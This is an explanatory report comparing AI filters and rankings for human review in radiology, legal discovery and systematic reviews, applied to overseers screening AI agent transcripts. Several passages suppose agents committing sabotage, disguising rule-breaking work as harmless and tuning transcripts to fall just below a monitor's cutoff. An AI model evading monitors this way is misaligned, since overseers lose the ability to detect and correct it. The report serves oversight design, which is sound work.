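Even where a correct answer exists, finding enough examples for calibration can take a lot of work. Suppose the company with 10,000 transcripts a week wanted to calibrate a filter to keep 95% of the bad ones, using 120 bad transcripts, as many examples as the photograph experiment used. If 0.2% of transcripts were bad, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 randomly chosen ones to find 120. At 12 minutes each, that would take 12,000 hours, even if the reviewers recognised every bad one. The company could instead calibrate the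 filter on staged misbehaviour, but the 95% would then apply to staged cases and might not hold for real ones.

The promised rate is also only an average. Hullman and colleagues point out that a filter can keep the true answer much more often for some kinds of case than for others. For example, a filter averages 95% if it keeps the true answer in 99% of common cases, which make up nine tenths of the total, and in only 59% of unusual ones. An oversight team may care most about the unusual cases, since those could include new types of misbehaviour.

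The calculation behind that average assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. This was true of photographs from a single collection. Transcripts change whenever a company updates its agents or gives them new tools, which may leave the cutoff in the wrong place. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* notes that people's behaviour also changes as they adapt to an AI that intervenes repeatedly, so calibration on their earlier behaviour no longer holds.

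The experiments also did not test deliberate deception. They used material such as photographs of animals, whereas an AI agent that has broken a rule may describe its work in a way that makes it look harmless. If the agent can learn what the filter passes, it could produce transcripts that fall just below the cutoff. Ordinary past transcripts would not show how often that succeeds.

Hullman and colleagues' other objection concerns knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks. The participants had little such knowledge, because they saw the same photographs as the classifier and the same burning forest as the game's AI agent. A strict filter does more harm when the overseer has information to add, such as a colleague's tip about a transcript outside the shortlist.

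*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment designed with oversight in mind, in which an AI rated the cases it was confident about and people rated the rest. Most forms of AI assistance did not make the people more accurate, but showing them the AI's search results and selected evidence did. Accuracy over all cases was 91.3% with this evidence and 89.3% with no assistance. The AI narrowed what people needed to read but did not restrict the answers they could give.

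Counterfactual harm raises a further problem in screening because it compares the filter with a person working alone. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, a strict filter removes five of the 20 bad ones. An overseer reading 200 at random would have had a 2% chance of opening each of those five, and would have recognised 80% of the bad ones they opened. On average, the filter therefore loses 0.08 findings that the overseer would have made alone, while raising the total from about 0.3 to 12. By this measure the filter does almost no harm, even though it hides five cases of sabotage from the overseer. A team choosing between a filter and a ranking therefore also needs to compare the two directly.

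## Medical triage by reordering the queue or removing cases

Hospitals and researchers have tried both ranking and filtering on medical scans. Most scans show nothing wrong, and radiologists, the doctors who interpret them, often have more than they can read promptly. An AI can move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, or it can clear normal-looking ones so that no radiologist reads them. Unlike the people who labelled animal photographs in the experiments with strict filters, radiologists are specialists, and much of their work is screening.

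Nabulsi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, simulated both reordering and removal with a single AI that estimates how likely a chest X-ray is to be abnormal. Sorting the queue by that estimate shortened the average wait for a report on an abnormal X-ray by 8% to 29% in two collections of hospital X-rays. In the removal simulation, radiologists read only the X-rays that the AI had not classed as normal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, calculate that this removed 30% of the 7,747 X-rays in the larger collection, including 46 (2.5%) of the 1,838 abnormal ones. Sorting removed no X-rays, so radiologists still read all the abnormal ones, but their workload did not fall.

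### Moving suspicious scans forward

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of AI that prioritises scans. Software that reordered the queue cut turnaround time, the time until a report is ready, by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notice cut it by 7.6%. A notice helps only if a radiologist sees it and stops other work to open the scan, whereas a reordered queue brings up the urgent scan next without the radiologist having to decide anything. The two figures come from different studies, so differences between hospitals may explain some of the gap. Average savings ranged from about 4 minutes for bleeding inside the skull to 30 minutes for chest diseases.

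Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, measured a much larger effect in Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and then, after a four-week break, read the same X-rays in an order set by AI. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

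Reordering can't explain most of that. Moving some X-rays forward moves others back, yet reports on X-rays that the AI classed as normal, and so put last, also came 89% sooner. In the second session, the AI also helped write the reports, which cut the median time radiologists spent on each X-ray from two minutes to about half a minute. The radiologists had also seen the X-rays before. The difference within the AI session better indicates the effect of the order. Reports on critical X-rays took 42 minutes on average, compared with 88 minutes for normal ones.

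The randomised trial LungIMPACT tested the effect of AI prioritisation separately from the effect of AI help with reading X-rays. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital groups. AI software assessed every X-ray, and radiology staff could always see its marks on the image. On randomly chosen days, the software also flagged in the worklist each X-ray it suspected was abnormal, so that staff could report those first.

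| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan, a more detailed X-ray scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The median wait for a report fell by 27%, which is between Momin and colleagues' averages for notices and for reordered queues. This fits a system that sent notices but left staff to act on them.

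Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, which could have hidden a benefit. But when Woznitza and colleagues counted only scans within 14 days, the median time to a scan was eight days in both groups. They suggest that the hospitals had too little capacity to report X-rays immediately and to arrange the next tests sooner. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff reported X-rays at once and sent patients with suspicious results straight for a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Similarly, reading a suspicious transcript a day earlier does little to help an oversight team if the engineers who can suspend the agent meet only once a week.

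### When the AI ranks a sick patient low

Prioritisation lengthens the wait for patients whose illness the AI misses, as Thompson and colleagues' queueing model also predicts. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated this with records of how quickly a Hamburg hospital took and reported chest X-rays. Their AI checked each X-ray for eight findings and sorted the queue by the most urgent one it detected, starting with pneumothorax, in which air around a lung can make it collapse.

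| Order of the queue | Average wait with pneumothorax (minutes) | Longest wait with pneumothorax (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 |
| AI that misses 18% of cases | 36 | 1,178 |
| AI that misses 5% of cases | 37 | 1,293 |
| AI that misses 18% of cases, with a cap on waiting | 39 | 979 |
| AI that makes no mistakes | 30 | 320 |

Prioritisation more than halved the average wait, but it added almost five hours to the longest one. If the AI doesn't flag an X-ray, every flagged X-ray that arrives later goes ahead of it. Making the AI more sensitive didn't shorten the longest wait, probably because it also raised more false alarms. The share of patients without pneumothorax who were wrongly flagged for it rose from 5% to 20%, so a patient the AI still missed had to wait behind more people.

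To limit long waits, Baltruschat and colleagues set a maximum waiting time. Once an X-ray reaches it, the software moves that X-ray to the front of the queue, whatever the AI detected. For patients with pneumothorax, this cut the longest wait by more than three hours and added about three minutes to the average. The longest wait could still be longer than in a queue ordered by arrival. For congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, it was 1,357 minutes with the cap and 916 in order of arrival.

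The simulated radiologist also emptied the queue once a day. If scans kept arriving faster than radiologists could read them, more and more would reach the cap, and the queue would drift back towards order of arrival. A cap would therefore be little help to the overseer with 10,000 transcripts.

In LungIMPACT, the AI classed the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer as normal. Radiology staff still read all 55 and reported 22 as abnormal. The median time to diagnosis was 50 days for those 22 people and 38 days for the 450 whose X-rays both the AI and the staff considered abnormal, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 177 days for the 33 people whose X-rays both considered normal.

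Another 53 people with cancer had X-rays that the AI flagged but staff reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which staff definitely made a mistake, since a faint shadow may look suspicious only in hindsight. Still, moving a scan to the front of the queue gets it read sooner but does not ensure that the reader recognises what it shows.

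### Clearing normal X-rays without a reader

In the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, AI cleared an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays as normal. Its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was 97.8%, so it sent 978 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays to radiologists and cleared the other 22. In some of the studies, "abnormal" covers dozens of findings, so not all of those 22 patients would have needed treatment.

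The averages combine very different filters. The 42.3% that Vasilev and colleagues call a weighted average is the plain mean of results from 15% to 99.8%, so a study of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of a million. The AI that cleared 99.8% also cleared a third of the abnormal X-rays, 1,011 out of 3,033. A hospital could not expect to save that much reading and keep sensitivity near 98%.

The most favourable large study is by the reviewers themselves, Vasilev and colleagues. Their AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays from preventive check-ups in Russia and missed only 290 abnormal ones, for a sensitivity of 99.9%. But the review's table lists no false alarms, so it counts as abnormal every X-ray that the AI did not clear. That would make 45% of the X-rays abnormal, although Vasilev and colleagues put the usual prevalence at between 1% and 20%. If the true prevalence were 1%, the 290 missed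 X-rays would be about 5% of the abnormal ones, and the sensitivity would be 95%. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies tested the AI on new X-rays as they arrived.

### One reader instead of two

An AI can also reduce the number of radiologists who read a scan without removing the scan from review. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University,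 whose researchers led the trial.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that reduction came only from dropping second readings, about 88% of the mammograms had a single reader. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

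More detections are not always a benefit, because some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are better evidence of what readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports the trial's final results, published in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 cases among some 53,000 women. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading, but the difference was too small to show that it was better.

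MASAI's results do not separate the effect of dropping second readings from the effect of the AI's marks. Single reading may have missed some cancers while the marks helped radiologists find a larger number. Norwegian data give reason to suspect such misses. With the software version MASAI used, 87% of the cancers radiologists found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers, which people tend to miss, would have had one reader instead of two.

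*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* is the main paper on the German PRAIM study, in which radiologists read every mammogram, including those the AI had tagged as normal. Cancer detection was 18% higher with the AI, and among women called back for further tests, the share who had cancer was 20% higher. The study did not assign women to the AI at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to these gains. The AI also alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram normal that it had rated highly suspicious, so the gains are hard to attribute to the normal tags.

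### Why people miss what they rarely see

People who search for something rare miss a larger share of it than people who search for something common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

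Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When they read the same 100 mammograms as a separate batch, they missed 12%.

Part of the explanation is that people who have seen hundreds of normal images end each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. Showing them a higher share of abnormal images reverses this, but it can also make them raise alarms too readily. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, expect radiologists who read only the mammograms an AI has kept to find some cancers they would otherwise miss, but also to call back more healthy women.

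Filtering and ranking both change how common disease is among the scans a reader sees. A filter that removes mostly normal scans raises the prevalence in those that remain. Ranking raises it at the front of the queue but lowers it at the back, where readers expect normal scans and are usually right. If the AI puts a cancer at the back, the reader sees it when they are least likely to notice it.

### How much better readers must become

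A filter that removes a few scans showing cancer can still leave the total number of cancers found unchanged if radiologists read the remaining scans better. Suppose that 10,000 scans include 60 cancers, and that an AI removes 4,000 scans, one of which shows a cancer. Radiologists who recognise 80% of cancers would have found 48 by reading every scan. To find 48 of the remaining 59, they must recognise 81.4%, a relative improvement of about 1.7%.

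In general, if the filter keeps a share Se of the cancers and readers were equally likely to recognise those it removes, the improvement they need is

(1 − Se) / Se

For the average sensitivity of 97.8% in Vasilev and colleagues' review, this comes to 2.2%.

The experiments don't establish that a modest filter would bring even a 1.7% improvement through prevalence alone. In the experiment with radiologists, missed cancers fell from 30% to 12% when prevalence rose from below 1% to 50%, but the filter in the example raises prevalence only from 0.6% to 0.98%. To reach 50% without discarding a scan that shows cancer, the AI would have to remove 9,880 of the 10,000 scans.

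A ranking also provides most of any benefit the filter does. Radiologists who read down a ranked queue start with the same 6,000 scans at the same prevalence, then read the 4,000 that the filter would have removed. If they recognise the one cancer in those 4,000 half the time, the last 40% of their reading finds half a cancer on average. The filter finds more cancers only if radiologists use the time it saves to find more than half a cancer extra among the other 6,000 scans, an improvement of about 1%. If they spend that time on other work, the hospital still gains, but the filter finds fewer cancers than the ranking.

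Bernstein and colleagues calculated the balance for 114,229 real mammograms, 864 of which came from women with cancer. Radiologists had already read every mammogram in the usual way, and at least a year of follow-up had shown which cancers they missed. The researchers simulated filters with Mirai, an AI that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

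| Mammograms removed | Cancers removed | Removed cancers that radiologists had caught | Remaining cancers that radiologists had missed | Share of those missed cancers they must now find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 56% | 123 | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

Radiologists had missed 19 of the 49 cancers that the second filter removes, so only the other 30 count as a loss, as in counterfactual harm. The required improvement rises quickly as the filter removes more cases, because the filter takes away cancers that radiologists were catching and leaves fewer missed ones for them to find. At the 75% cutoff, even if radiologists read every remaining case perfectly, 75 more women would have undetected cancer than before.

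That cutoff maximises Youden's J, a standard statistic that adds the share of cancers a test catches to the share of healthy people it clears. The statistic weights the two shares equally, which is a poor fit for screening because a missed cancer usually matters far more than an unnecessary reading.

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a filter could remove 36% of mammograms without increasing the number of missed cancers. The estimate assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining scans, and the researchers stress that the 30% is hypothetical. Their filter was also less accurate than the one in the illustration above, removing 5.7% of the cancers instead of 1.7% even though it removed a slightly smaller share of the scans.

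Removing mammograms from the queue avoided false alarms that ranking probably would not. At the 36% cutoff, the removed mammograms included those of 2,444 healthy women whom radiologists had called back for further tests, 27% of all such false alarms. A ranking would leave those mammograms in the queue, where radiologists would probably call many of the women back again. But if radiologists became more suspicious of the scans the filter kept, new false alarms would offset some of the gain.

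If the software in LungIMPACT had removed every X-ray it classed as normal, staff would not have read 22 X-rays from people with cancer that they reported as abnormal. To make up for that, they would have had to recognise 22 (42%) of the 53 cancer patients' X-rays that the software flagged but they reported as normal.

### What a "normal" label does to readers' care

An AI's label can reduce a radiologist's reading to a quick check. In the Singapore study, radiologists' median reading time fell by 90%, from two minutes to 12 seconds, on X-rays that the AI classed as normal, and by 36% on critical X-rays. Some of the time saved was typing, since the software assembled the reports from the AI's findings and a normal X-ray needs few words. But 12 seconds leaves little time to look for something the AI has missed.

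The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of X-rays, but added a finding of their own in only 3%. Perhaps the AI rarely missed anything, or perhaps the radiologists checked its marks carefully and searched less where it had made none. Sridharan and colleagues set out to measure speed, not accuracy, so their results fit either explanation.

The same doubt applies to the 33 people with lung cancer in LungIMPACT whose X-rays both the AI and the staff classified as normal. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray, but in other cases staff might have looked less carefully because the AI had found nothing. Woznitza and colleagues list this kind of reassurance among the possible harms of AI, but the trial cannot measure it because staff saw the AI's results in both groups. A direct test would hide the normal labels from a random half of the staff and compare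 how many cancers each half missed.

False alarms can also make readers careless about the AI's warnings. Expert reviewers examined X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and judged 11,284 of the AI's findings of opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) to be wrong and 7,931 to be right. Staff said they quickly dismissed most of the false findings. That habit saves time, but it could lead them to dismiss a correct warning.

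These results weaken one argument for ranking, which is that a person still sees everything. A hospital that labels the end of its queue "normal" still pays for a reading of every scan, and patients may assume those readings were more careful than they were. Hiding the labels would help only a little once readers had learned that low-risk scans come last. Mixing low-risk scans among the others would work better, but urgent patients would wait longer.

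### Lessons that depend on follow-up

Hospitals can measure waiting times, workload and the effect of a cap within days. Counting missed cancers takes much longer, because researchers must wait for them to be diagnosed. In MASAI, researchers could count interval cancers because women whose cancers had been missed were later diagnosed. Bernstein and colleagues excluded every mammogram without a year of follow-up.

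Short follow-up makes an AI and its readers look more accurate than they are. LungIMPACT included X-rays up to the end of December 2024 and followed patients until 5 June 2025, so the last patients had about five months to be diagnosed. That is less than the median time to diagnosis of 177 days for people whose X-rays both the AI and the staff considered normal. Some cancers that both missed had probably not been diagnosed when the study ended, which would make the count of 33 too low.

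Overseers of AI agents often have no such follow-up. A tumour that everyone missed usually grows until symptoms bring the patient back, but a flaw that an agent hides in a program may never cause a failure that anyone traces to the transcript. The findings about queues therefore apply to oversight more easily than the figures for sensitivity do. A team can have people audit a sample of the removed transcripts, but it will count any sabotage that also deceives those readers as a correct removal.

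Bernstein and colleagues also had a record of what people decided about every case without the AI's selection. This let them distinguish the 30 cancers that the filter would have caused radiologists to miss from the 19 that radiologists had missed anyway. A team can no longer collect such a record once it starts to filter, so an oversight team that wants the same comparison must collect it beforehand.

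## Estimating what was missed below the cutoff

An overseer who reads the top 200 of 10,000 transcripts learns how many of those 200 are bad, but that count puts no limit on how many of the other 9,800 are bad. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any process that selects some items for people to examine. For example, two collections could have the same top 200 transcripts, while the other 9,800 are all harmless in one collection and all bad in the other. The overseer would read the same transcripts and reach the same verdicts either way, so no calculation from those verdicts can distinguish the two collections.

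The proof applies equally to a filter and to a ranking that the overseer stops reading at rank 200. Finding fewer bad transcripts further down a ranking suggests that few remain below the cutoff only if the AI's order is good, which the overseer needs to check. Someone therefore has to read some of the unread transcripts.

### How a selector repeats its own omissions

A dataset has selective labels when people learn the truth about a case only if an earlier decision led someone to examine it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known a version of it called verification bias, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only some patients also get the definitive test.

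Selective labels also cause a feedback loop when a monitor learns from overseers' findings. If a monitor gives low scores to transcripts in which an agent commits sabotage through a calendar tool, overseers don't read them, and the next monitor's training data contain no labelled examples of that sabotage. If the company also counts unread transcripts as harmless, it trains the next monitor to treat calendar sabotage as normal. That monitor may still appear very accurate, because the company tests it only on the kinds of transcript already being selected.

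*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this in a setting modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where a call's outcome becomes known only if a worker decides to follow it up. Every method that learned from outcomes performed worse when it could learn only from the calls that were followed up. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that the standard statistical corrections for this problem often fail, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. These corrections usually give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, which is impossible for calendar sabotage if nobody has ever labelled a case of it.

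### What a clean audit sample rules out

An audit sample avoids this problem because people read transcripts chosen at random, not by the AI. If a share p of the unread transcripts is bad, the probability that n random draws include no bad transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n random draws include no bad transcripts, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n (the "rule of three").

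For 300 clean draws, the limit is 1%, so the 9,800 unread transcripts could still include up to about 98 bad ones. Reading the 300 takes 60 hours and provides only weak reassurance. The limit is five times the prevalence in the whole collection, so the team still can't conclude that the unread transcripts are cleaner than average. To rule out more than 20 bad transcripts, the team needs 3 × 9,800 / 20, or 1,470, clean draws, which would take one person more than seven weeks to read.

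The rule of three slightly overstates the work, because an auditor does not draw the same transcript twice. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a more exact formula. To rule out m or more bad items in a pile of N, with a probability of error of at most δ, an auditor needs

n ≥ N × (1 − δ^(1/m))

clean draws. Ruling out 21 or more with 95% confidence takes 1,303. A cleverer procedure could reduce this only so far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, if the pile contains no bad items, any valid audit must read at least (1 − β − δ) × N/m of them on average, where β is the highest acceptable chance of failing to clear such a pile. With β and δ both at 5%, that is 420 transcripts. The minimum holds even if the auditor chooses each transcript in light of the previous ones, provided the audit assumes nothing about where bad transcripts are.

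The unread pile in the running example contains five bad transcripts. An audit of 300 transcripts would have an 86% chance of missing all five. An audit of 1,470 would have a 56% chance of finding at least one, and finding just one would raise the upper limit from 20 to about 32.

When bad items are rare, even a low limit on the number missed can leave recall in doubt. The AI put 15 bad transcripts in the top 200. If up to 98 more could be in the unread pile, the AI may have selected only 15 of 113, or 13%. With a limit of 20, the figure is 43%. To show that the AI selected at least 75%, its true recall, the team would have to rule out six or more misses. That would require drawing 3,852 transcripts from the pile without finding a bad one, but the pile contains five, and a sample that large would include at least one of them 92% of the time. At this prevalence, one week's audit can rule out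 very low recall but can rarely confirm good recall.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only 80%, 300 apparently clean draws are consistent with up to about 122 bad transcripts, rather than 98. The team must choose its selector before it looks at the audit results. If the team uses the misses it finds to improve the monitor, it needs a new sample to test the improved version.

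### Sampling more heavily near the cutoff

If the AI's scores are informative, most of the bad transcripts it missed should be just below the cutoff. An audit can sample that region more heavily and correct for this by weighting. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator counts each bad item in the sample as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated number missed = Σ 1/πᵢ

The sum is over the bad transcripts in the sample, and πᵢ is transcript i's chance of being sampled. A bad transcript with a 1 in 48 chance therefore counts as 48.

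Suppose an auditor has time to read 300 of the 9,800 transcripts below the cutoff. An even sample draws all 300 from the full 9,800. A weighted sample draws 100 from the 200 transcripts at ranks 201 to 400, where each bad one found counts as two, and 200 from the remaining 9,600, where each bad one found counts as 48. The table compares the two methods for different locations of the five missed transcripts. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number missed.

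| Location of the five bad transcripts | Chance of finding any: even sample | Chance of finding any: weighted sample | Typical error: even sample | Typical error: weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at ranks 201–400 | 14% | 97% | 13 | 2 |
| Two at ranks 201–400, three below | 14% | 77% | 13 | 12 |
| All below rank 400 | 14% | 10% | 13 | 15 |

The middle row is the running example. The weighted sample is much more likely to include a missed transcript, but it hardly improves the estimate of how many were missed. This is because most of the uncertainty comes from the three missed transcripts that the AI ranked very low.

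The last row shows what happens when the AI gives bad transcripts very low scores, for instance because an agent's account of its work was misleading. The weighted sample then does worse than the even one. A clean result is also weaker evidence about the lowest ranks, since 200 clean draws from 9,600 transcripts still allow about 144 bad ones. An auditor who worries about deception should therefore keep a large part of the sample for the lowest-scored transcripts. Excluding them entirely would be worse still, because the estimate would leave out any bad ones among them.

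### A one-off cutoff or a list that changes as people read

Lawyers have long experience with this problem. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search a million documents and hand over those relevant to the other side's request. Software that helps choose which documents to read is called technology-assisted review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) treats technology-assisted review as the one narrow exception to a general lack of evidence about how reliable legal AI is.

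*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared two main approaches. With a one-off classifier, reviewers label some training documents, and the software learns from them, then selects the documents for people to review. With continuous active learning, reviewers label the highest-ranked documents, the software learns from their decisions and re-ranks the rest, and the cycle repeats.

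Cormack and Grossman compared continuous active learning with a one-off classifier trained on randomly chosen documents. They simulated both on eight review tasks, with between 293,549 and 1,118,116 documents each. To find 75% of the relevant documents, reviewers using continuous active learning had to read between 4,000 and 18,000 documents. With the one-off classifier, they had to read between 7,000 and 99,000, even when Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to choose the best size for the training set.

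A one-off classifier trained on the documents whose classification was least certain did almost as well as continuous active learning, but only when the training set was the right size. In one task, reviewers needed to read 7,000 documents with the best training set size and 237,000 with a training set of 2,000. With re-ranking, nobody has to decide in advance when training is complete.

Re-ranking can still fail if it starts without good examples. In one task, 0.25% of documents were relevant, and a random starting set of 1,000 contained two of them. Reviewers then had to read 637,000 of the 723,537 documents to find 75% of the relevant ones, compared with 6,000 when they started from a keyword search. Sabotage is slightly rarer in the running example, so a team should start its monitor with known or staged cases rather than a random sample.

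Cormack and Grossman also explain how a small random training set can create a blind spot. Suppose a collection has a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but perhaps no relevant spreadsheets, so the software might learn that spreadsheets are never relevant. Cormack and Grossman doubt this bias would persist under continuous active learning, because the software has to suggest other kinds of documents as reviewers use up the easy ones. But an overseer who reads only 200 transcripts may stop before that happens.

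The evidence for high recall also has a selective-labels problem. In the four tasks taken from real legal proceedings, Cormack and Grossman counted as relevant only the documents that the original lawyers had handed over. A method's measured recall therefore did not fall when it missed relevant documents that the lawyers had also missed.

### Elusion tests and stopping rules

Elusion is the share of relevant documents in the unread pile. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample from that pile and stop the review if they find few or no relevant documents. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, warn that low elusion does not guarantee high recall. When bad items are as rare as in the running example, elusion is low even if the AI has missed all of them.

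Another problem is that teams often respond to a failed test by reviewing more and testing again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, point out that this makes them likely to stop after a lucky sample. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a pile that should fail. If further reviewing hardly changes the pile, the chance that it passes at least one of ten tests is about 40%.

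Lewis and colleagues propose choosing the stopping point before the review begins. Reviewers first read random documents until they have a set of relevant ones, and the main review continues until it has found a specified number of these. To be 95% confident of 80% recall with a set of 14, it must find all 14, because a review with 80% recall would do so 4.4% of the time. With a set of 158, it can stop after finding 135. The larger set takes more work to build, but it often reduces the total work, because the main review is less likely to continue far beyond 80% recall. Even the smallest set is impractical when sabotage is rare, because finding 14 bad transcripts at a prevalence of 0.2% would take about 7,000 random readings.

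A fixed filter has an advantage here because a team can test it once, after the selection is complete. Lewis and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's antitrust division had a model agreement covering only reviews with a separate selection stage. They attribute this restriction to the lack of valid stopping rules for reviews in which the ranking keeps changing.

Researchers writing systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question, must also decide when to stop reading. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested several stopping rules on past reviews, aiming to find 95% of the relevant records with 95% confidence. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed that target in 39% of runs. Their own rule, which tests a random sample of the unread records, missed it in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading.

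Most of that reading is done to show that few relevant studies remain. In one collection, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant studies when 5,029 records remained. To be 95% confident that they had reached the target, they had to rule out three or more relevant studies among those records, which would mean drawing about 3,180 at random and finding none relevant. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen saved slightly more, 17%, by treating the latest records in the ranking as if they were a random sample. This is safe only if the records the AI chooses are at least as likely to be relevant as random ones, which may not hold for deceptive transcripts.

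Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, compared stopping rules on 135 sets of studies about the accuracy of medical tests.

| When the review stops | Average recall | Documents left unread |
|---|---|---|
| New relevant studies become much rarer | 91% | 75% |
| A weighted sample suggests that recall has reached its target | 98% | 60% |
| Reviewers have reached three relevant studies chosen at random beforehand | 99.9% | 49% |
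| The evidence settles whether the test's false-positive rate is acceptable | 31% | 85% |

The rule in the last row finds less than a third of the studies, but those studies led to the same answer as the full evidence 97% of the time. The rule suits a review that has to answer one question, but not a screening task in which every case of sabotage matters separately.

An overseer may sometimes have only one question, such as whether to suspend an agent, and a single clear case could settle it. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, propose continuing only while

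ρ × V > c

where ρ is the chance that the next document provides evidence that bears on the decision, V is the value of removing all uncertainty and c is the cost of reading. If certainty is worth 100 hours of work and a transcript takes 12 minutes, the overseer should stop once ρ falls below 0.2%.

Few published reviews use rules this careful. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews and found 115 that used machine learning for screening. Of these, 96 let software exclude records that nobody read, and 57 of the 96 did not say how they chose the stopping point. Nine excluded records below a fixed score, which ranged from 0.1% to 70%, and none justified its choice with data. The other 19 of the 115 used AI only to rank the records and had people read them all, although 12 assigned one reader instead of two to the lower-ranked records.

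### Results with language models

Language models can screen documents from written instructions, without a large set of labelled examples. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a review that researchers regularly update. The model kept every study the researchers finally included and would have saved 65% to 85% of the screening work. But it kept between 58% and 100% of the records that people had selected for full reading, depending on the update.

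*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 had a recall of 90% to 100% and reduced the workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced the workload by 76% to 99%, but its recall was only 77% to 89%. Each review contained 20 to 70 eligible studies, too few to establish near-perfect recall. A model that finds all 20 eligible studies in a review could still miss 14% of similar studies in the long run.

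Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, explain that a test by the law firm Redgrave compared two document-review tools unfairly. In the test, a language-model tool, aiR, found 88% of the relevant documents in a collection of 45,004, while an older machine-learning tool found 64%. But the older tool got credit only for documents that junior lawyers also marked as relevant, while aiR's results were counted without that check. When the lawyers had the final say over both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for aiR. Without the lawyers, recall was 97% for the older tool and 88% for aiR, though the 97% includes every relevant document among the 34,409 the older tool had put forward, most of which were irrelevant.

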